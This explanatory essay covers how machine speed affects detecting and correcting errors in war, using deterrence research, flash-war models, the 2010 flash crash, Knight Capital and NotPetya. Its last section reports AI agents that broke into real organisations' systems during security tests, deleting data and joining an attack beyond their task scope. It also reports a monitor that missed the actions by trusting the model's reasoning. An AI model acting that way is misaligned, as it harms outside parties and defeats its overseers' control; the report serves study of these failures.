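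Nuclear threats are harder to believe, because carrying one out could be suicidal if the enemy can retaliate. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead of certain war, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day. Its owner could not stop it, and it would run until the opponent complied. A 1% risk each week becomes about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year, so the opponent has a reason to give way soon and enough time to do it. A much higher risk could start the war before the opponent had time to comply.

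The Soviet Union built something closer to automatic retaliation, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. By most accounts, the system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

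The defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system because new weapons leave its president too little time to respond. A leader who is certain that retaliation will follow an attack has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false, so automating the last step could give people more time to think about the earlier ones.

### Are automated threats more believable?

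In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. In one version people keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

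| Sample | Design | Believed chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Putin's red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Each read one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount |
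| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions, in random order | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

Only the first sample showed both effects clearly, and the wording used for it was the most likely to produce them. It stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override.

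The result for members of parliament (MPs) is hard to reconcile with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters. The nine-point effect also amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

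In the first sample, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, although the MPs saw no difference. Fear of an accident may help whoever is making the threat, as it does with Schelling's roulette wheel. Still, 42–47% of the first sample supported crossing the red line, depending on the version. These people had also been assured that the system was switched on, and a real government might not have that assurance.

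In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that governments should take this danger seriously. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a government could also use an automated threat to protect a conquest, as in the Estonian story. They think most leaders would hesitate to hand a launch decision to a machine. But a government might do it if it feared a strike on its leadership, if AI made a sudden conventional defeat more likely, or if it was already losing a war. A government might also falsely claim to have such a system, since doubt alone could make an opponent back down. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep nuclear launches under human control.

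### When the commitment rests on a mistake

A threat that nobody can withdraw remains in force even after someone discovers that a sensor was wrong. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, grants that an automatic response might deter an enemy by leaving no doubt about what will happen. But he argues that the danger outweighs any bargaining advantage, because an intruder could feed the system false data, or a third party could stage an attack that appeared to come from someone else. Johnson describes his argument as mostly deductive, since there is little evidence about nuclear escalation to support either side of the debate.

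The disagreement depends on whether an automated threat would prevent more wars than it starts by mistake. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 3% to 1%. It then reduces the overall chance of war only if its own chance of firing by mistake is below about 2% a year. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150 years of operation without a mistake. They could run simulated attacks instead, but Horowitz warns that developers of any AI warning system have no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on, and that their simulations may differ from a real attack.

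The risk also depends on what triggers the system. A nuclear explosion on one's own territory, combined with a dead link to the leadership, is much harder to mistake or fake than a radar track. The imaginary Russian system in the experiments would launch when it detected aircraft or missiles, so one bad reading might be enough to set it off. That earlier trigger might stop NATO from intervening, which Dead Hand could not do, but it would rely on much weaker evidence.

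An override would let people correct a mistake, but an enemy who knew about it would have reason to doubt the threat. To make the threat fully credible, a government would have to deliberately give up the chance to correct mistakes.

Two sides can also make conflicting commitments. Schelling described people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives. Neither can then back down, even if both would have given way had they known about the other's offer. Automated forces could repeat this problem much faster. Suppose Red's missiles launch automatically if Blue's bombers take off, and Blue's bombers take off automatically if Red's missiles leave their shelters. Either side could then start a war by flying its bombers or moving its missiles in an exercise.

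### Conventional and cyber operations

Outside nuclear war, a first strike seldom disarms a whole country. If it destroys a tenth of the enemy's forces and cuts the attacker's loss from 100 to 90, a government should wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) recounts how Ukraine's security services launched a surprise attack in June 2025 with drones hidden in cargo trucks near Russian air bases. Russia continued the war after the attack.

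In one exception, on 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, largely on the ground. The threshold can also be low for one unit even if it is high for the country as a whole, because it depends on the ratio between the two losses, not their size. If two warships are within missile range, whichever fires first may sink the other, so both captains have a strong reason to shoot. Their governments can still wait, because losing a ship does not disarm a country. Whether the clash becomes a war may then depend on whether leaders can intervene before other commanders or automated systems retaliate.

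Conventional forces can also commit a government with less risk of a false alarm. Britain leads the NATO force in Estonia, and having its troops there makes it harder for Britain to stay out if Russia invades. An invasion is hard to mistake for anything else, and the troops' presence does not automatically launch anything.

Cyber operations are poorly suited to this kind of commitment. A commitment influences an opponent only if the opponent can see it, but a government that reveals its access to an enemy network helps the enemy block it. The next software update can also remove the access, which gives the attacker a reason to use it early. The defender is usually under less pressure to act early, because a country that loses some of its networks still has most of its weapons and can often restore its data.

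Networks that carry nuclear orders are the main exception. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* links Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine to fears about the security of nuclear command and control. Johnson (2021) describes how a third party could attack such a network and make the victim think a rival was preparing a first strike. Some networks carry both conventional and nuclear orders, so even an intruder who wanted only to spy on conventional forces could cause the same alarm. An officer who discovered the intrusion might have to decide what it meant while the network was still working.

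## How machine speed affects the detection and correction of errors

A mistaken order does no lasting harm if someone notices the mistake, decides to cancel the order and gets the cancellation through before the first irreversible effect. The three steps follow one another, so their total has to fit inside the correction window, W:

time to notice + time to decide + time to recall < W

Suppose a drone needs 12 minutes to reach a building that analysts have wrongly identified as an arms depot. An analyst finds the mistake six minutes after the order, the commander takes three minutes to agree, and the recall message takes one minute to arrive. The drone therefore turns back after ten minutes, with two minutes to spare. If a faster drone covers the distance in eight minutes, the same recall arrives two minutes too late. Even an instant recall message would not save the building, because finding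 the mistake and getting the commander's agreement take nine minutes.

### From one error to many

Software that picks targets usually keeps working after its first mistake, so a fault can repeat until someone intervenes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty system could do before then. In the simplest case, where every action after the fault is wrong,

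errors before the stop = rate of action × delay

If a system gets every action wrong at 40 actions an hour and it takes half an hour to stop it, it makes 20 errors. If new software raises the rate to 400 an hour and the delay stays the same, it makes 200. To keep the total at 20, people would have to cut the delay to three minutes. Computers can shorten some of that delay, but not the ten minutes an officer might need to understand what has gone wrong.

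A fault that affects only some actions does less harm per hour but takes longer to detect. Suppose a system carries out 40 strikes an hour and its supervisors become suspicious after the third wrong one. If every strike is wrong, this takes four and a half minutes. If one in ten is wrong, it takes about 45 minutes on average, and the three wrong strikes are scattered among about 27 correct ones.

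A drone with four missiles can make at most four wrong strikes before it has to reload. But identical drones normally run identical software, as Scharre points out, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and 50 such drones could make 200 wrong strikes. Removing every flaw beforehand is unrealistic. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lower rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most of them would presumably do little harm.

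A person who must approve each attack can refuse to approve another after a mistake. Scharre compares a supervisor who can only interrupt attacks with a passenger in a self-driving car that has a steering wheel. An attentive passenger can take over when the car is moving at walking pace, but in dense motorway traffic the wheel gives "merely the illusion of control".

### Why mistakes are harder to notice

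Automation can also lengthen the first step, noticing an error, partly because several programs often draw on the same data. One wrong entry can then appear on every screen, so comparing the screens is not an independent check. Watson warns in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that small data errors can spread quickly through connected military networks in this way.

The reasoning behind an output may be hidden too. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, so even their designers may not know why they gave a particular answer. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though the images looked to people like static or wavy lines. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a machine's mistakes may still not resemble a person's,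 so a reviewer's experience with human error is a poor guide to where to look for them.

Software outputs also tend to look finished, even when the underlying information is uncertain. Watson imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific in which software combines satellite images, radar returns and radio emissions, and warns that a rival may be preparing to launch missiles. Within minutes, political leaders receive a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, although nobody is certain what the ships are doing. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent text for careful judgment. They also hold that such models only imitate deliberation, but the worry doesn't depend on that. A lieutenant's draft often marks guesses with a blank box or a question mark in the margin, whereas software can fill in every box in the same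 confident tone.

Some effects appear in a different organisation from the one that caused them. Suppose a cyber unit's software responds to an intrusion by shutting down part of a network that an air-defence radar depends on. The air-defence crew don't know about the shutdown, so when the radar goes offline they suspect an attack. Both units' records are accurate, but nobody has compared them.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect failures to be harder to see, trace to a cause and stop when many different AI systems and people interact. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and add that AI monitoring might make some failures easier to see.

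### When two automated forces react to each other

The cyber unit and the radar crew serve the same government, which can order both to stand down, but two hostile forces have no common superior. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe political crisis in which each side has deployed a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate through software, close to the other's. (The US Department of Defense had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones in 2016.) A swarm that waits may be destroyed, so its software has a fraction of a second to respond to any sign of attack. That sign could be a sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame.

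Once the first swarm fires, the other side's sensors detect a real attack and its software fires back. Both sides then have accurate evidence that the enemy is shooting, so neither can safely stop just because the first alarm turns out to be false. Johnson adds that a threatened state's response can look like unprovoked aggression to the state that alarmed it. When the first ten shots fall within a few seconds, investigators may need days to establish who was responding to whom.

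People often call this scenario a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive a sudden fall in American share prices.

Neither side can rule out an escalating exchange by testing only its own software. Suppose Red's program answers any attack with 1.5 times the force it received, and Blue's answers with 0.6 times. Each round of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the fighting dies down. If Blue's engineers raise their figure to 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the fighting grows, even though Blue still hits back with less force than it received. Blue can't predict this without knowing Red's figure, and Scharre notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. A government that published its algorithm would also show the enemy how to trick it.

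The pace of replies determines how far the fighting goes before anyone can intervene. Suppose each reply, from either side, is 20% stronger than the one before. After n replies the intensity is 1.2ⁿ times its starting level, which passes double after four replies and ten times after 13. Reaching the tenfold level takes 13 days at one reply a day, but only 13 seconds at one reply a second. A president who needs an hour to reach the other capital by telephone could end the slower exchange before the second reply, but would be far too late to keep the faster one below the tenfold level.

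This example depends on several assumptions:

- **Each reply is stronger than the last.** If each were 20% weaker, the intensity would drop below a tenth of its starting level after 11 replies, and a faster pace would only end the fighting sooner.
- **There is no ceiling on force.** If neither side could exceed four times the starting level, growth would stop at the eighth reply. The damage would be smaller, but a fast exchange would still reach the ceiling in eight seconds.
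- **Nobody pauses.** Reloading, losing contact with the target or a rule to hold fire would all break the sequence.
- **Each side can hit the other within a second.** Most forces can't.

Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but, as Scharre observes, no outside authority can pause a war. During the Cold War, as Altmann and Sauer note, people who received false warnings of nuclear attack had some time to check them, and from 1963 Moscow and Washington also had a hotline. Rivals could agree on similar measures for automated forces, but Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers built up their crisis procedures over decades, and that no comparable procedures exist yet for AI more advanced than people.

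Proponents of this argument acknowledge its limits. Altmann and Sauer expect this kind of escalation only when both sides have autonomous weapons, which excludes many wars. Their evidence that programs can trigger each other comes from trading and online pricing, not combat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a more recent review, still relies on the comparison with flash crashes. These cases are reasonable evidence that fast feedback can occur between programs nobody has tested together, but we can learn little from them about how often military programs would amplify an attack rather than damp it.

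### The case for fighting faster

Some attacks arrive too quickly for people to review them. A missile flying at 900 metres a second and detected 20 kilometres away will hit in about 22 seconds. If the crew need 30 seconds to check the radar track, the missile will hit before they finish. Many armed forces therefore have defences that can identify and shoot down incoming missiles or mortar shells automatically. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, treat these systems separately because they are fixed in place or mounted on ships or trailers, work within tight limits and fire at objects, not people. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but it also makes an exception for time-critical defence.

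A slow force may also lose. Watson argues that when the time from finding a target to striking it falls from hours to minutes, the enemy has much less chance to move or adapt. If a rocket launcher drives off ten minutes after firing, an army that needs an hour to approve a strike will hit empty ground or whoever has arrived since. Delay can therefore cause mistakes too, because information goes out of date while people review it. A drone that needs no instructions has the further advantage that it keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

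It is hard for one country to limit what it delegates to machines if its rivals do not. Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, also raised the possibility that enemies would automate their attacks more completely to gain an advantage. Watson describes a "stability paradox", in which faster decisions make forces more effective in battle but leave leaders less time to deliberate, signal and correct mistakes.

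### Can AI give people more time?

Horowitz writes that faster detection of missile launches could "buy back time" and ease the mental load on leaders, allowing them to reason more carefully instead of relying on snap judgment. If a missile lands 25 minutes after launch and analysts need six minutes to confirm the detection, leaders have 19 minutes left. Software that confirms it in one minute would give them 24.

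The leaders keep those five minutes only if nobody else uses them. A military staff could spend the time preparing more options, or a government could decide that 19 minutes was enough and set an earlier launch deadline. Horowitz adds that the benefit depends on how much people trust the software. He expects many technologies to go through a period of overconfidence, when users skip checks, and then a period of too little trust, before expectations match performance. In the second period, officers might disregard a program that had correctly identified a warning as false.

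AI can also shorten the time it takes to notice a mistake. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. In the earlier example of 40 actions an hour, suppose the half-hour delay consists of 20 minutes to notice the fault, five to decide and five to stop the system. A monitor that notices the fault in one minute cuts the delay to 11 minutes and the number of errors from 20 to about seven. This works only if the monitor does not share the fault. The US National Security Commission on AI also expected that well-designed and well-tested weapons could reduce accidental attacks.

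More automation does not always mean less correction. The same technology can raise the rate of action and shorten the delay before errors are corrected, so the outcome depends on which changes more. An army that buys targeting and monitoring software together might make fewer mistakes than before, but one that buys only targeting software, because a commander can count its results, probably won't.

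### What still slows a war down

Weapons and troops take time to travel. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. If each side waits for the other's missile to land before replying, the 13 replies in the earlier example would take more than four hours instead of 13 seconds. Two governments could talk in that time, though they might not reach an agreement.

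Horowitz applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible. After finding a mobile missile launcher, the attacker has to pass its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. In 20 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 13 kilometres. The attacker would also have to track and hit all the launchers at about the same time while the other side tried to hide them.

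A flash war is most plausible in computer networks, in electronic warfare and between forces already within range of each other, because other forces take time to move. That delay is less reassuring if a fast exchange can start a slow war. If a sensor error leads two swarms to destroy each other and sink a patrol ship, the governments will have hours to decide what to do next, but they will be responding to the deaths of sailors rather than just a sensor error.

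Armed forces also have reasons not to give up control. Horowitz argues in a 2026 article that militaries want weapons that work, and that a weapon liable to attack the wrong target does not work well. Leaders also want to keep control over escalation. He reports that the difficulty of fully testing AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. His argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. It is weaker for a cheap drone whose operator is about to lose the radio link, because the operator may have to choose between an imperfect autonomous attack and no attack.

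Horowitz also describes how fast conventional war could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if people keep control of them. A government that fears losing before it has time to think may adopt launch on warning, or give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire. Both policies would leave less time to correct a mistake, and neither requires AI in the nuclear forces.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) doubt that AI will produce very fast wars. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of people who can judge what matters and what to do. In war, the data are often messy and the aims unclear. An algorithm might estimate that a truck is carrying ammunition, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the families living beside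 the road. They therefore expect organisational friction and uncertainty to persist, and people to become more important.

This argument applies better to planning a campaign than to intercepting a missile, because officers can settle the aim of an interception in advance. Friction can guard against errors, but it can also delay their correction. An organisation that takes two hours to agree on a strike may take as long to agree that the strike was wrong. If the weapons act on their own in the meantime, friction delays the correction but not the attacks.

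### Observations that could separate the two cases

Evidence from nuclear forces is still lacking, but some from ordinary operations would be fairly easy to collect. If the critics are right, a force's rate of action should rise faster than its delay in correcting errors falls as it automates, and people should spend less time examining the evidence before each irreversible act. If AI instead gives people more time to decide, they should spend longer examining the evidence and catch a larger share of mistakes before any harm is done.

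An armed force could measure how targeting software affects the detection and correction of errors by planting known errors in exercises, such as a hospital on a target list, and timing how long its staff take to find and stop them with and without the software. The test should run at the pace of a real operation, because a team that catches every planted error at five targets an hour may miss most of them at 50.

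A test for flash wars would need two teams to write control software without seeing each other's code, and then run the programs against each other in a simulated crisis with occasional false alarms. If the fighting died down in nearly every pairing, the case for expecting flash wars would be much weaker. If it often grew, there would be evidence for the assumption that each reply is stronger than the last, which is now only illustrative. A calm result would be less conclusive than a violent one, because allied teams may think more alike than real enemies do.

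Records from actual operations would be better still. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry a secure "glass box" to store the sensor data and every exchange between the machine and its operator. They designed it to help investigators check treaty compliance, but the same records would show how long each operator had to look at the evidence before the weapon fired.

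## Failures of digital systems that already run at machine speed

Software in stock markets and on computer networks has for years acted faster than people can check it. Investigators have used detailed records from both to reconstruct some of the worst failures almost to the second, including when people noticed, what stopped the software and how much of the damage anyone could undo.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

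On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and set out the sequence of events in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

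At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A seller who uses this rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts the fund's program sold. They soon began selling them again, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200.

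In a simplified case with no other trading, such a loop grows when each contract the program sells changes hands more than about 11 times within a minute. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts. If each changes hands 10 times, the volume is 1,000 and the program sells 9% of that, or 90 contracts, in the next minute, so the selling dies down. If each changes hands 12 times, the volume is 1,200 and the program sells 108, so the selling grows.

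The fast programs did not have to malfunction for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every account's transactions in the E-Mini market and found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. These traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000.

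In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, the contract's price fell 1.7%, too fast for a person to work out what was wrong. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in it for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The market reopened with an auction, and according to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the next three minutes. This is decent evidence that machine speed can help correct errors as well as cause them.

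Pauses by individual firms worked out much worse because they mainly removed buyers, whereas the exchange's pause had held back buyers and sellers alike. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that halted when prices moved too far, so that staff could consider whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many of these firms withdrew from the market. Each had a good reason to stop, but sell orders kept arriving. Some shares sold for a cent because so few buyers were left, while others sold for $100,000.

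Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60% or more away from its level at 2:40. Their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades already allowed this (Federal Register, 2010). They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. The reversal was only partial, since an investor whose shares had sold at half their 2:40 price fell short of the 60% threshold and had to accept the loss. In June the SEC (2010) announced proposals to clarify which trades exchanges would cancel, alongside new automatic pauses for individual shares.

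### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled,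 because the counter no longer stopped it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

Knight's staff could have caught the mistake before it did any harm. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and the recipients did not usually read them.

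After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they made the sensible first guess of reversing the latest change, and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This started the old code on those servers too.

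The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, it would have made about 450,000 trades at the same average rate, instead of 4 million. To do that, they needed only permission to disconnect the system before they understood the fault.

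Under the clearer rules on cancelling trades, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks, and Knight bore the cost of the rest. Other firms had bought and sold in good faith, so cancelling every trade would have passed much of the cost of Knight's mistake to them.

### NotPetya

The crash and the Knight failure both happened in a regulated market, among firms that were not trying to destroy each other. NotPetya, by contrast, was an attack with malicious software, which appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it.

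The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It then copied itself from computer to computer without further instructions. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but it also collected passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could expose others that were fully up to date. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a large Ukrainian bank's network went down in 45 seconds.

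NotPetya had no effective limit to keep it in Ukraine. A multinational's internal network usually crosses national borders, so an infected computer in its Ukrainian office could bring down machines on other continents. The software even reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. It spread without anyone approving each new victim, and nobody could recall it.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying was useless because even the attackers could not have restored the files. Ordinary ransomware displays a code from which the criminals can work out the victim's key, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that NotPetya's code was random characters. Victims had to wipe their machines and rebuild them from backups, if the backups had survived.

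The Danish shipping company Maersk nearly lost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. It kept about 150 copies, which regularly updated one another. This protects well against the failure of one server but not against software that reaches all of them. According to Greenberg, the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

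Meanwhile, cranes and gates stood idle at some of Maersk's port terminals, and lorries queued outside with containers that nobody could process. The drug company Merck had to interrupt production. A hospital group in Pennsylvania postponed operations, and workers at Chernobyl measured radiation with hand-held instruments because the automatic monitoring was down. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

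NotPetya did not lead to war between Russia and the countries outside Ukraine whose companies it hit. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and the American response included sanctions. A fast, widespread and largely irreversible attack therefore need not lead to fast retaliation when people decide on the response and have months to do it. The outcome might have been different if the software had disabled a missile-warning network instead of container terminals.

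### Attacks designed to be undone

Rowe's 2010 paper on reversible cyberattacks describes four designs meant to avoid permanent damage. An attacker can encrypt the victim's data and hand over the key when the fighting ends, or scramble a computer system in a way the attacker knows how to reverse. An attacker can also intercept important data and return it later, or trick the victim into thinking a working system has failed.

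NotPetya resembled the encryption design but had no usable key. A victim could not tell the difference from the locked screen, so reversibility may do little to calm a crisis unless the attacker says the data can be recovered and the victim believes it. A victim who doesn't believe it may wipe the disks and destroy data that the key would have restored.

Even a genuine decryption key may be of limited use. In 2021 criminals encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast. The company paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool, but the tool was reportedly so slow that staff kept restoring systems from their own backups. The criminals had attacked the business network, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. That shutdown caused fuel shortages, which a decryption key could not reverse.

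Restored data can also be out of date. If an attacker locks a supply depot's records for a week and then returns them intact, the records will be missing that week's deliveries, and some units may already have gone without ammunition.

Rowe acknowledges that it is difficult in practice to design an attack that only the attacker can easily repair. The attacker has to know which machines the software has reached, keep a separate key or stored copy for each, and test the repair beforehand on systems like the victim's. Software that spreads by itself soon reaches machines nobody planned for. An attacker could confine it to a list of known targets, but compiling the list takes time and the attack might miss something important. A commander in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the less reversible design.

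### AI agents that entered real systems

In 2026 several AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks step by step, broke into outside organisations' computers during security tests. The AI company Anthropic examined four such incidents in September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

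| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | Effects outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated another organisation's machine as part of the exercise | Changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems; the model entered a security company's database |
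| Internal research model | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then recognised a real company and stopped | Broke into a company's application |

More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, but classed only 31% of the evidence as indicating that they were. A separate copy of the model classed 66% that way when Anthropic showed it the same evidence piece by piece. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong and concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

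Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a person time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April and their discovery to 24 July. Anthropic found the remaining incident, from January, in August. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In the January case, the model tried to give up the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

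An automated monitor might not have shortened the delay. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Its input included the model's reasoning, with the statements that nothing was real, and it treated those statements as true. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. The program was not an independent check while it relied on the model's own account.

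Agents can also take harmful actions when they know the relevant facts. In a larger incident at OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

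OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were using Hugging Face users' credentials by 10 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert followed on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI's investigators connected the company's own agents to the attack. But an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how far the agents had got. Like Knight, OpenAI had an internal warning that did not lead anyone to stop the system in time.

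The affected organisations can replace stolen passwords, rebuild servers and perhaps restore the deleted account from a backup, but they cannot make data private again once someone else has a copy. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not remove any copies that other people had already downloaded.

### How far the comparison with war holds

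The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* calls the 2010 crash a compelling parallel to war, and argues that if automated systems can run out of control in a tightly regulated market, they could do so even more easily in battle. It overstates the role of high-frequency programs by calling them the primary drivers of the crash. The regulators' account starts with one large, badly designed sell order in an already nervous market, and Kirilenko and colleagues found no change in the fast traders' behaviour. The difference matters for armed forces because screening each program is a good remedy for rogue programs but a poor one when normal programs produce the trouble together.

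The remedies that worked in 2010 depended on institutions that enemies at war do not share. The exchange was a neutral third party that could see every order in its market and stop all trading at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes that states create a substitute by treaty, with automatic pauses built into each side's systems. Without such an agreement, an army that pauses alone is in a worse position than the trading firms that withdrew, because a firm that stops trading avoids losses on new trades, while an army that holds its fire can still be attacked.

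War has no equivalent of the exchanges' decision to cancel 20,761 trades. When a sound company's shares fall by half for no reason, other people can also make money by buying them, which pushes the price back up. An enemy has no similar reason to help repair a burning radar station, and may instead see an opportunity to attack again.

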